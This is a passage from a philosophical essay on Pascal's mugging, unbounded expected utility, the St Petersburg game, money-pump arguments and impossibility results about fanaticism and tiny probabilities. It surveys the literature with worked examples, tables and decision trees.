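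Suppose the stranger's whole story, including the magic, takes 1,000 bits to write as a program. Its prior probability is then about 10⁻³⁰¹. Raising the number of victims from 3↑↑3 to 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few more bits, so the probability falls by a modest factor while the stakes become too large to write in ordinary notation. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by 10⁻³⁰¹ barely changes it, so an agent who puts no upper limit on the total value of lives should pay. Yudkowsky posed this as a problem for an artificial intelligence that acts on such calculations when a person would dismiss the stranger. Yudkowsky would not pay either, but had no principle to justify refusing.

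*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the case into a dialogue with much smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to return ten times its contents tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is honest at one in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal replies that a larger promise is less credible. The mugger then claims magical powers and, before naming a reward, asks Pascal how likely the mugger is to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, who values every further day equally. The mugger promises 10¹⁸ happy days, which are worth 100 days in expectation, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

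Pascal's mistake, if it is one, is to assign the same probability to promises of every size. In a sequel, *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) complains that Bostrom's numbers are too small to raise the original problem, since anyone can give the mugger's claim a probability below 10⁻¹⁸. A story that takes 332 bits to describe has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is enough to offset a promise to save a googol lives. But to offset a promise to save a googolplex lives (10 to the power of a googol), the description would have to be more than a googol bits long, and it is plainly shorter than that.

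### Sums that never settle

A theorem suggests that an agent of this kind has a problem even if no mugger appears. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) considers an agent learning how an unknown environment responds to different inputs. The agent gives some probability to every computable function that fits the data so far. These probabilities may shrink very fast, provided that some positive computable function stays below them. Utility is unbounded, and its absolute value is at least as large as some unbounded computable function. Under these conditions, the expected utility of any input the agent has not yet tried is undefined.

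1. List all computer programs and pick an untried input. Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for that input, ignoring programs that never finish.
2. No program can compute B, and B exceeds every computable function infinitely often.
3. For each n, build a hypothesis that fits all the data so far but predicts an outcome whose utility has an absolute size of at least B(n).
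4. The hypotheses' probabilities shrink no faster than a computable rate, so infinitely often the utility is large enough to make up for the low probability, and the product of the two has a size of at least 1.
5. A sum with infinitely many terms of that size cannot converge.

Keeping the five dollars therefore has an undefined expected utility too. The rule cannot rank untried options, so it does not require this agent to pay the mugger. Two years later, de Blanc (2009) listed several ways out in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, such as considering fewer hypotheses or using a utility function that no program can compute, and suggested that bounded utility may be the simplest. An agent can also avoid the problem by letting probabilities fall so steeply that no positive computable function stays below them. Penalties tied to the size of the stakes can have this effect.

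### Penalties for large claims

The economist Robin Hanson proposed one such penalty in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post. If X people exist, only a few of them can each control the fate of all the others. Before considering any evidence about their own position, people should therefore put their chance of being one of those few at roughly one in X. When the mugger multiplies the number of victims by a trillion, the probability falls by the same factor, so the expected number of deaths does not change. How seriously to take the mugger then depends only on the strength of the evidence.

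Yudkowsky objects that this penalty can make a person impossible to convince. In the sequel, the mugger offers to save a googolplex lives and opens a hole in the sky to prove the offer is real, but the other person still refuses. Overcoming a prior probability of one in a googolplex requires evidence that is a googolplex times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. No human experience is that strong, because the chance that the person's neurons rearranged themselves to produce a false experience is always greater than one in a googolplex. The same person later rejects a colleague's theory of dark energy, although it is simple and fits all the data. The theory would allow our descendants to create a googolplex people, which would give people alive today influence over that many lives, so the penalty applies to it too.

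The penalty is less drastic at realistic scales. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that its future depends on the hundred billion humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of those humans is around 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and human eyes send the brain roughly a million bits a second. Yudkowsky finds the penalty unsatisfying but knows of no better prior than one that penalises both complexity and influence.

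Its effect on the charitable fund is harder to judge. People born so far make up about a millionth of the 10¹⁷ in the fund's calculation. We have plenty of evidence that we are among the first hundred billion humans, but we would have the same evidence if humanity were about to die out. Someone who therefore treats the long future as a million times less probable, without penalising a short one, values the long shot at 100 lives instead of 10⁸ and takes the safe bet. This reasoning is a form of the doomsday argument, which many philosophers reject.

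Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue with a more direct penalty. Their Pascal will not name a probability before hearing the reward, and instead gives a formula for the probability that the mugger would keep a promise of x days of bliss:

p(x) = 1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

The expected gain, x × p(x), is below a millionth of a day for every x, so no single promise is worth a wallet. The mugger then introduces a Boss, who says that whenever the mugger promises x days, another 2ˣ people will silently promise the same. Pascal had put the chance of a promise of x days at 1/2ˣ. The 2ˣ extra promises cancel that factor, which leaves an expected gain of

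1/(10⁶ × 1,001) + 2/(10⁶ × 1,002) + 3/(10⁶ × 1,003) + …

The terms rise towards one millionth, so the sum grows without limit. Pascal gives the Boss's story a probability of only 10⁻¹⁸, but an infinite sum divided by 10¹⁸ is still infinite.

The Boss succeeds only because Pascal penalised each promise separately. A penalty based on the total number of days on offer would cap the expected gain again. Hiller and Hasan also complain that Pascal's only reason to choose one formula over another is that he wants to keep his wallet, and this is harder to answer. The severity of an outcome is usually no evidence about whether it will happen. One contributor to the discussion of Yudkowsky's post points out that the first nuclear physicists had to work out whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and could not dismiss the idea on the grounds that so many people would die. Hanson's penalty has better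 support, since positions of great influence are rare.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *what is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* argues that penalising large utilities is the most promising way to justify refusing a mugger. "Recklessness" here means fanaticism. The post concedes that an agent who applies this penalty may still take some long shots.

### Opposite muggers

Hiller and Hasan prefer a different solution, modelled on the many-gods reply to Pascal's wager. Another stranger in the alley might give Pascal 10¹⁸ days of bliss for turning the mugger down. Pascal left this possibility out of the calculation only because nobody had mentioned it. If it is as likely as the mugger telling the truth, the two cancel, and Pascal should keep the wallet. Hiller and Hasan do not recommend ignoring small probabilities in general. A driver should still count the slight chance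 that a car's emissions will do harm, because staying at home carries no matching risk.

Hiller and Hasan add that the mugger's request is itself evidence against the mugger's powers, since someone who could grant quadrillions of happy days would hardly need a wallet. This justifies a very low probability, but it does not make the probabilities on the two sides equal. Yudkowsky had already pointed out that with stakes of 3↑↑↑↑3, any difference between the two probabilities, however small, dominates the calculation. Hiller and Hasan accept that Pascal should pay if the balance favours the mugger, but they think Pascal has no reason to give either side more weight. Lacking such a reason does not give Pascal grounds to think the two sides exactly equal. If the mugger's request does tip the balance towards refusing, then refusing muggers becomes the most valuable thing Pascal can do, and he should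 go to great lengths to find muggers to refuse.

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) presents a mugger whose argument doesn't rely on magic. The mugger asks for a pint in a quiet pub, appealing to plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that everyday actions will affect it. Hiller and Hasan reply that at least some of these effects cancel out. That is believable for a pint of beer, but less so for the fund if it has any evidence that its long shot is more likely to prevent extinction than to cause it.

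### Planning for one's own mistakes

Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, asks whether Pascal would do better to plan ahead, knowing that people estimate tiny probabilities badly. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of mugger. On Pascal's evidence, one kind is honest with probability 10⁻¹⁶ and the other with probability 10⁻²⁰, but Pascal cannot tell them apart and guesses at random. Whatever he guesses, the average probability of honesty is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Every mugger offers a reward whose expected value, calculated from Pascal's guess, is 1.5 times the value of the wallet.

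If Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days, which are worth only 0.75 of a day by the average probability, so Pascal should plan to refuse. If Pascal guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to offer 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, which are worth about 7,500 days by the same probability. Pascal should therefore plan to turn down the muggers who seem more honest and pay those who seem less so. This strange advice arises because an unusually low estimate is more likely to be too low.

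An agent in this model could just ignore the worthless guesses, so Russell also considers an agent whose estimates are informative but imprecise, with errors measured in orders of magnitude. Here too, Pascal should mark down surprisingly high estimates and mark up surprisingly low ones, much as statisticians shrink noisy estimates towards an average. But the correction is always finite, so a large enough promise still outweighs it. Russell concludes that allowing for error helps with the practical problem of how far to trust a charity's estimate of a speculative project, but not with the theoretical problem of unlimited stakes.

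### Snow in Los Angeles

Many people who would refuse a mugger would still take some very long shots. In an undated manuscript, *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares two requests for pocket change. In Mugger, a shifty man promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children, and promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn seven days from now. Even if the offers have the same expected value, Kaczmarek would refuse the first and accept the second.

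The proposed explanation is that snow in Los Angeles is merely unlikely, while interdimensional magic would overturn our understanding of the world. Kaczmarek first considers ignoring any outcome that would require a large enough change to the agent's picture of the world, but rejects this. Suppose two rival theories of gravity are equally credible, and a home-made device will destroy the world if one is true and do nothing if the other is. The first theory may look absurd from the standpoint of the second, but nobody should switch the device on. In the final version, an outcome counts as outlandish only if the agent scarcely believes any theory in which it occurs, and those theories are improbable even together. Agents may, but need not, ignore such outcomes.

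This matches most people's reactions to the two cases, and it stops muggers from winning by telling a bigger lie. But it is still a cutoff for small probabilities, applied to theories instead of events, so it has the same problem of where to draw the line. It also does not justify the fund in ignoring the long shot, because humanity could survive for the next billion years without magic.

### The St Petersburg game

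The St Petersburg game raises the same problem without any dishonest strangers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced it in 1713. Someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads, and the player wins 2ⁿ dollars if that happens on toss n. The expected winnings are

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

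A player who maximises expected money should therefore pay any finite price to play. Yet anyone who pays 100 dollars will lose money 63 times out of 64.

No real casino could pay every prize. If the most it can pay is 2³⁰ dollars, about a billion, the game is worth only 31 dollars. That is a good reason not to pay much in practice, but it does not defend the rule in principle. If a player thinks there is even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the casino has unlimited funds, the expectation is infinite again. Hiller and Hasan regard the mugging as the deeper problem partly for this reason, since a mugger does not have to prove he has the funds.

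In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, argued that an extra dollar matters less to the rich than to the poor, and proposed measuring the utility of money by its logarithm. The expected utility of the prizes is then

(1/2 × ln 2) + (1/4 × ln 4) + (1/8 × ln 8) + … = 2 ln 2 = ln 4

A player with no other money should therefore value the game at 4 dollars. Bernoulli applied the logarithm to total wealth, so a millionaire should pay up to about 21 dollars.

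Logarithmic utility solves only the original St Petersburg game. In 1934 Karl Menger pointed out that larger prizes bring the problem back. If the prize on toss n is e raised to the power 2ⁿ, the first four prizes are about 7 dollars, 55 dollars, 3,000 dollars and 9 million dollars. Their logarithms are 2, 4, 8 and 16, so the expected utility is infinite again. Large enough prizes can make expected utility infinite for any utility function without an upper limit, however slowly it rises, which is one of the main reasons to think that utility must be bounded.

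### A ticket better than every prize

An agent who gives up expected utility but remains fanatical still faces the paradox. Given a poor outcome o₀ and a better one o₁, fanaticism implies that some outcome o₂ is so good that a 1/4 chance of it, with o₀ otherwise, is better than o₁ for certain. Some o₃ is likewise so good that a 1/8 chance of it, with o₀ otherwise, is better than o₂ for certain, and so on. For someone who maximises expected lives saved, o₀ could be saving no lives, and o₁ to o₄ could be saving 1, 5, 41 and 657.

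In the St Petersburg game, the player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins o₁ if that takes one toss, o₂ if it takes two, and so on. A ticket for this game has a 1/8 chance of o₃, and all its other prizes are better than o₀, so it stochastically dominates a gamble that gives o₃ with probability 1/8 and o₀ otherwise. That gamble is better than a guaranteed o₂, so by transitivity the ticket is too. The same reasoning shows that the ticket is better than every other prize. Its holder therefore knows before the first toss that, whichever prize the ticket yields, they would rather have a new ticket.

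The construction uses only fanaticism, stochastic dominance and transitivity, with no utility function. But it assumes that agents must rank prospects with infinitely many possible outcomes, and a fanatic may reply that principles which work for finite lists often fail for infinite ones. An agent like de Blanc's cannot make this reply, because it gives some probability to infinitely many hypotheses in every decision.

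The philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek devised a related game, the Pasadena game, in which the expectation is undefined instead of infinite. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player gains 2ⁿ/n units of utility when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. Multiplying by the probabilities gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order the sum is ln 2, about 0.69. If each gain is followed by two losses, as in 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …, the same terms add up to half as much, and other orders can give any total. Nothing about the game makes one order correct. A second game that pays one unit more for every outcome is obviously better, but its expectation is also undefined, so comparing expectations cannot explain why.

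### Intuitions against a rule

One wrong answer refutes a rule that is meant to apply to every case, but a critic first has to know that the answer is wrong. Yudkowsky wrote, "I'd sooner question my grasp of 'rationality' than give five dollars", while asking what standard could show that the calculation was mistaken. The intuition against paying is a poor guide if something other than the probabilities and stakes produces it. Strangers who promise magic for money are usually lying, and anyone who pays one mugger can expect more of them. Philosophers can stipulate that these facts do not matter, but readers may still react to them. In Kaczmarek's snow case, which removes the magic but keeps the long odds, the intuition reverses.

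A further difficulty is that nobody can picture 3↑↑↑↑3 people, and Yudkowsky has seen readers treat such numbers as "a billion". A reader who would feel the same about a billion deaths is not responding to the stakes in the example. A lottery with known odds, such as a one-in-a-googol chance of a wonderful future, removes the worry about dishonesty, but readers still have to judge numbers they cannot picture.

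The St Petersburg game and de Blanc's theorem depend much less on anyone's sense of scale. It is strange to prefer a ticket to every prize it could yield, whatever the prizes are, and a rule for comparing options has failed if it leaves the value of nearly all of them undefined. A defender of expected-utility maximisation who accepts this has to give something up, but the cases do not settle what. Someone who keeps the five dollars might have a bounded utility function, ignore small probabilities, or think the probability that the mugger is honest is much lower than 10⁻¹⁸. Only ignoring small probabilities requires abandoning expected-utility maximisation.

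## Arguments from repeated and sequential choices

A bet that looks foolish on its own may make sense as part of a series. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents two main kinds of argument for expected utility: theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and arguments about long-run results. Money-pump arguments also involve a series of choices, but they concern needless losses rather than average gains.

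### The long run

Suppose someone pays five cents for a 10% chance of a dollar. A single bet will probably lose, but 10,000 independent bets cost 500 dollars and will almost certainly pay out between 900 and 1,100 dollars. By the law of large numbers, the average result approaches the expected value as the number of bets grows, so a person who accepts every favourable bet almost certainly ends up ahead of one who refuses them all.

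The smaller the chance of success, the more tries it takes for the average result to approach the expected value. If each try has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, a million tries give a 0.1% chance of at least one success, and it takes about 690 million tries to reach a 50% chance. The average typically comes within 10% of the expected value after around 100 billion tries.

Suppose a million planets each have a charitable fund that must choose between saving 1,000 lives for certain and taking the long shot. If every fund takes the safe bet, they save a billion lives in total. If every fund takes the long shot, there is a 99.9% chance that they save nobody. The long-run argument for a policy is that it will almost certainly do better. By that test, all the funds should take the safe bet if there are a million planets, but the long shot if there are ten billion.

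An essay on Pascal's mugging, *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, applies this reasoning to one person's life. Someone who accepted one deal a second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion deals. If each had a 10⁻²¹ chance of paying off, the probability that none did would be 0.999999999998. The essay suggests ignoring probabilities so small that the expected number of successes in a lifetime is below one. Readers objected that this would rule out wearing seat belts, and that the result depends on how people group their risks. A one-in-a-million chance of catching a disease seems negligible, but someone who runs that risk with a million different diseases will probably catch at least one.

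A defender of the long-run argument can reply that the bets need not be alike. People insure houses, change jobs and give to charities over a lifetime, and their total gains will still be close to the expected total if the bets are independent and no single bet dominates. Suppose the fund makes 1,000 grants, each with an independent 10% chance of saving 10,000 lives. The expected total is a million lives, and the actual total will very probably be between 800,000 and 1.2 million. Adding the long shot raises the expected total about a hundredfold but almost certainly leaves the actual total unchanged.

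Pooling the fund's long shot with other people's doesn't help either, because bets on human extinction all depend on the same event. If a million funds each lower the risk by 10⁻⁹ and their effects add up, together they lower it by a tenth of a percentage point. That may well be worth the 3.5 trillion dollars it would cost, but all the funds still share a single outcome. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to make the later bets that would bring the average back up. The long-run argument is a good reason to maximise expected value when risks are frequent and moderate, but the fund needs some other reason to take the long shot.

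A separate argument concerns growth over time. In 1956 the engineer John Kelly worked out how much a gambler who reinvests all winnings should stake, and the physicist Ole Peters has more recently argued that economists should replace expected utility with average growth over time. Consider a bet that raises a player's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player who stakes everything each time will lose about 5% a round in the long run. In bets like this, maximising growth means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, which was Daniel Bernoulli's rule. The usual objection is that the argument applies only to wealth that multiplies. Lives saved by separate grants add up instead, because the fund does not put the lives it has already saved at risk when it makes another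 grant.

### Cyclic preferences

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms by looking for situations in which people who violate it would pay for something they could have kept for free. These people must know the whole series of offers in advance, because losing to someone who knows more is not irrational.

A professor has a contract for a full professorship at 5,000 dollars (A). The alternatives are an associate professorship at 5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at 6,000 (C). The professor prefers A to B and B to C for the prestige, but prefers C to A because it pays so much more. A dean offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging 20 dollars each time. A professor who considers each offer in isolation will accept all three and end up back with contract A, having lost 60 dollars.

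Foresight prevents this. The professor can see that the third swap will be tempting, so accepting the second would mean ending up with A and paying 60 dollars. The professor therefore accepts only the first swap and keeps C. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz presented a pump that defeats such planning, in which the exploiter repeats any offer that the agent refuses. But the argument assumes that agents would still trust themselves to choose rationally after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoided this assumption with a tree in which each choice that foresight recommends ends the series:

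```
1 ─┬─ pay $20 and keep A
   └─ refuse ─ 2 ─┬─ take B
                  └─ refuse ─ 3 ─┬─ take C
                                 └─ keep A
```

At choice 3 the professor would take C, so choice 2 is effectively between B and C, and the professor would take B. Choice 1 is then effectively between B and paying 20 dollars to keep A, so the professor pays. The professor could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

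One objection is that paying is reasonable, because the professor cannot make a later self refuse C. Gustafsson agrees that paying is reasonable given the professor's preferences, but he blames those preferences, since they are the only reason the later self would take C.

The argument assumes what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the tree the agent can still reach. At choice 3, for example, the professor should compare A with C and ignore the offers already refused.

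### Incomplete preferences

Suppose a donor has promised money to a literacy project (A) and could give it to a health project (B) instead, but can neither rank the two nor regard them as equally good. A small change would break a tie, but it may not let the donor rank these projects. The donor prefers A to A with a 20-dollar fee, but cannot rank B against either.

In the simplest pump, the donor swaps A for B, and then B for A with a fee. The donor's preferences forbid neither swap, but they don't require either, so the donor may stop at B. A cautious donor would refuse the first swap anyway, because it might lead to something worse than A and cannot lead to anything better. Gustafsson's stronger pump exploits that caution:

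```
1 ─┬─ A with a $20 fee
   └─ refuse ─ 2 ─┬─ A with a $40 fee
                  └─ refuse ─ 3 ─┬─ B
                                 └─ refuse ─ 4 ─┬─ A

└─ B with a $20 fee
```

At choice 4 the donor might take either option. A cautious donor therefore takes B at choice 3, because refusing it could lead to B with a fee and cannot lead to anything the donor prefers to B. At choice 2 the donor cannot rank B against A with a 40-dollar fee, and might take either. The donor therefore accepts A with a 20-dollar fee at choice 1, because refusing it could lead to the 40-dollar fee and cannot lead to anything the donor prefers. Refusing three times and then choosing A would have cost nothing.

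The argument's weak point is choice 4. A donor who planned from the start to keep A can do so there without going against any preference, so they don't need to be cautious earlier. Gustafsson replies that the plan has lost its purpose by choice 4, because the donor had ruled out B with a fee only because B was available without one, and it no longer is. But this shows at most that the donor may abandon the plan. Gustafsson's argument requires caution even from a donor who is certain to stick to it, which is hard to accept. The case against incomplete preferences is therefore less convincing than the case against cycles.

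### Violations of independence

Recall Allais's gambles with 100 tickets. Gamble C pays five million dollars on tickets 90–99, and gamble D pays one million on tickets 90–100. Suppose a gambler prefers C to D, but would rather have a million for certain than a 10/11 chance of five million. C amounts to an 11% chance of getting that 10/11 chance, and D to an 11% chance of getting the sure million, so the gambler violates independence. Now suppose the gambler already has C, and the draw takes place in two stages:

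```
1 ─┬─ pay $20 to keep C, with no later offer
   └─ refuse ─ first stage ─┬─ tickets 1–89: nothing
                            └─ tickets 90–100 ─ 2 ─┬─ swap for $1 million

└─ 10/11 chance of $5 million
```

The result depends on how the gambler plans. A naive chooser starts on the plan that looks best now, without asking whether it will still look best later. A sophisticated chooser predicts each later choice and takes it as given. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and sticks to it.

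| Chooser | Choice 1 | Choice 2 | Resulting prospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Refuses, planning to keep C | Swaps for the million | D |
| Sophisticated | Pays, to avoid the swap | Never reached | C, less 20 dollars |
| Resolute | Refuses | Keeps the 10/11 chance | C |

The sophisticated gambler ends up 20 dollars worse off than the resolute one, whichever ticket comes up. Gustafsson also describes a longer money pump for people who make Allais's choices but lack the extra preference for a sure million.

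In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond gave an argument for independence that needs no exploiter. Hammond's version of consequentialism implies that an agent with the same possible consequences available should choose the same ones, however the decision tree is arranged. It also requires agents to treat the rest of a tree as they would if it were the whole tree. A gambler who decides whether to swap after the first stage can end up with either C or D, just like someone who chooses between them at the start. After the first stage, the gambler takes the sure million, as in a simple choice between the million and the 10/11 chance. The gambler must therefore choose D over C at the start too, as independence requires. Gustafsson notes that decision-tree separability is weaker than Hammond's principle, but Gustafsson's argument also needs the premise that it is irrational to pay for something one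 could keep for free.

### Sticking to a plan

Resolute choosers escape all these pumps, so the arguments succeed only if resolute choice is irrational in these cases. Gustafsson questions how resolute choice could work. If the gambler still prefers the sure million at choice 2, keeping the 10/11 chance means acting against a preference that already takes everything into account. If making the plan changed the gambler's preferences, then the original preferences had to be abandoned, which is what the argument was meant to show. If the plan makes swapping impossible, the gambler has an extra option that is not in the tree, like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast.

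The gambler might instead care about keeping to the plan, so that a million dollars gained by breaking it is worse than a million dollars gained without breaking a plan. Gustafsson compares this to honouring a sunk cost. The economist Mark Machina had defended taking past possibilities into account with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than choose a child herself, and once the coin has landed she wants to stand by the result, even though she had no favourite before. Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, so getting the treat by a fair toss is a different outcome from getting it by favouritism. The gambler has no similar reason to stick to the plan.

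Tarsney also doubts that past decisions have this kind of authority. Plans are useful against weakness of will, but it is harder to see why they should override preferences that are rational when the time comes. But the resolute gambler gets C without paying, the best available result by the gambler's original preferences. It is awkward to criticise this gambler with an argument about avoiding needless losses, since no other chooser in the example avoids them. Separability is also close to what Allais's supporters deny. They think the value of an outcome can depend on what else might have happened, and they can say that this includes branches that chance has closed off. Pumps make violations of independence seem to lead to needless losses, but they are unlikely to persuade someone who already rejects separability.

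### A pump for fanatics

Gustafsson has no complete money pump for continuity. Someone who prefers two candy bars to one, but would accept no risk of sudden death to get the second, cannot be made to take a sure loss. But they would pay a fixed fee to remove any risk of death, however tiny, which Gustafsson regards as close to exploitation. An expected-value maximiser would stop paying once the risk was small enough. If value has no limit, however, the maximiser is still a fanatic, and Tarsney has constructed a money pump for fanatics.

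The pump uses three tickets for games like the St Petersburg game, each of which a fanatic prefers to any prize it could yield. The prizes are numbers of lives saved:

| First heads | Green | Blue | Blue Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 1 | 5 | 41 |
| Toss 2 | 5 | 41 | 657 |
| Toss 3 | 41 | 657 | 21,025 |
| Later tosses | Continues upwards | Continues upwards | Continues upwards |

The same blue coin toss determines the outcome of both the Blue and Blue Plus tickets, while a separate green coin determines the outcome of the Green ticket. The agent first chooses between Blue and Blue Plus. If it chooses Blue, it has no further choice to make. If it chooses Blue Plus, it sees how the blue coin landed and may then swap its ticket for Green before the green coin is tossed.

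1. However many lives Blue Plus has saved, the number is finite, and the agent prefers a Green ticket to any finite number. The agent would therefore trade away every result that Blue Plus could give.
2. A sophisticated agent foresees this, and sees that choosing Blue Plus really means getting Green.
3. Blue stochastically dominates Green, because each toss has the same probability and a better prize. The agent therefore chooses Blue.
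4. Blue Plus without the swap would have saved more lives than Blue, whatever the coin did.

Replacing Blue with "Blue Plus, minus a small fee" makes this a money pump in Gustafsson's sense. The agent would pay the fee to avoid the swap, but could have kept Blue Plus for free by refusing both offers.

Resolute choice would solve the problem, since a resolute agent could take Blue Plus and keep the result. But a defender of unbounded expected value who allows resolute choice must also allow the resolute gambler to keep C, and so can no longer use the money-pump argument for independence.

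Tarsney thinks the fanatic's best reply is that even rational agents may not always be able to avoid doing worse than they might have done when there are infinitely many possibilities. Gustafsson gives an example that involves no fanaticism. Someone offers an agent a little more money at each step of an endless series, but takes it all back, plus a penalty, if the agent never stops. Wherever the agent stops, stopping later would have paid more. Gustafsson concludes that passing up a sure benefit is not in itself a sign of irrationality, although paying for what one could keep for free still is.

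This reply has some force, because Tarsney's pump needs infinitely many prizes. If each coin is tossed at most three times, and anyone who throws no heads gets the third prize, Green is worth 12 lives in expectation. Every result of Blue Plus is better than that, so the agent keeps Blue Plus. The pumps against cycles, incomplete preferences and violations of independence need only a few outcomes, so a fanatic can consistently accept those arguments and reject Tarsney's.

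But the two infinite cases differ. The endless series of offers has no best plan, because stopping one step later is always better. Tarsney's case does have one, which is to take Blue Plus and keep the result, and only the agent's own preferences prevent the agent from following it. Tarsney considers the pump strong evidence against fanaticism, but would be open to accepting its conclusion if other principles made fanaticism unavoidable. An agent with bounded utility does not face this choice, because it never values a ticket above every prize the ticket could yield.

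## Impossibility proofs about tiny probabilities

An agent who gives up fanaticism to escape the money pump against it has to give up other commitments too. Philosophers have identified these by proving that certain principles about gambles, each hard to deny, cannot all be true.

### The devil's offers

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and they die that night.

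Every trade looks like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any view about such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- Recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism: any sure payoff is worse than even the tiniest chance of a large enough one.
- Timidity: at some point no increase in the payoff, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability. This remains true however strictly one defines "slight".
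- Non-transitivity: some A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

If a view is not timid, the devil can always follow one ticket with a better one that is only slightly less likely to work. Enough of these slight cuts bring the probability down to any level above zero. If "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is then better than the first, and the view is reckless. No limit above zero, such as a probability of one half, can stop the devil, because once the probability is close to the limit, one slight cut will reach it and another will pass it.

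Expected-value maximisers are reckless and accept every trade. Someone whose utility for extra years has a ceiling is timid, because near the ceiling living ten times as long adds almost no utility. The same argument applies to years of suffering. A reckless agent would accept many certain years of suffering to avoid a tiny chance of vastly more, and a timid one would refuse to make the suffering drastically shorter if that also made it slightly more likely. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a ceiling here, since an extra year of misery does not seem to become less bad as the years add up.

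Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that the devil's offers resemble the puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but it doesn't follow that a single grain is a heap. Likewise, no single trade seems to turn a probability worth considering into a negligible one, although the 50,000 trades together plainly do. Barrett therefore holds that a larger payoff can make up for a slight fall in probability only if the lower probability is not negligible, and that the boundary between negligible and non-negligible probabilities is vague.

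This explains very well why each offer is tempting and the final ticket is not. But the view is still timid, because somewhere in the vague region the agent would refuse a payoff a googol times larger if its probability were slightly lower. The vagueness only makes it hard to say where this happens.

The trilemma involves conflicting intuitions, so it matters how reliable they are. Wilkinson distrusts the intuition against fanaticism, citing a study in which many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another study, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. If people overlook a 1% chance, they are unlikely to judge a one-in-a-googol chance well. Barrett replies that reflection only strengthens the conviction that fanaticism is wrong. Defenders of fanaticism have therefore looked for arguments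 based on general principles rather than reactions to particular gambles.

### Lives on a distant planet

Separability is the principle that parts of the world a choice cannot affect should not change which option is better. Beckstead and Thomas use it to defend trades like the devil's, in an argument that Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, sets out in a general form. With the devil's first offer, and lives in place of years, it looks like this:

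| Prospect | Probability 0.999 | Probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 |
| Distant galaxy | 1 | 0 |
| X and the galaxy | 10 | 0 |
| Y and the galaxy | 1 | 1 |

X is better than Y because it offers more lives with a much higher probability. Nobody can affect the distant galaxy, so separability implies that X is still better when the galaxy's lives are included. The last two rows of the table are a 0.999 chance of ten lives and a certainty of one life. Anyone who accepts separability should therefore take the devil's first offer, and similar tables support taking the later offers.

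Barrett gives another argument, modelled on one by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, that does not involve a chain of trades. Suppose a long shot has a 0.2 chance of saving 1,000 lives and a safe bet saves one for certain. (A chance of 0.2 is not tiny, but it keeps the table small.) Suppose also that a distant planet has between zero and four inhabitants, depending on which of five equally likely states is the true one.

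| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe bet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Long shot and planet | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Safe bet and planet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

With the planet included, the long shot has equal chances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000 lives, while the safe bet has equal chances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The long shot stochastically dominates the safe bet, so it is better. By separability, it must also be better when the planet is left out.

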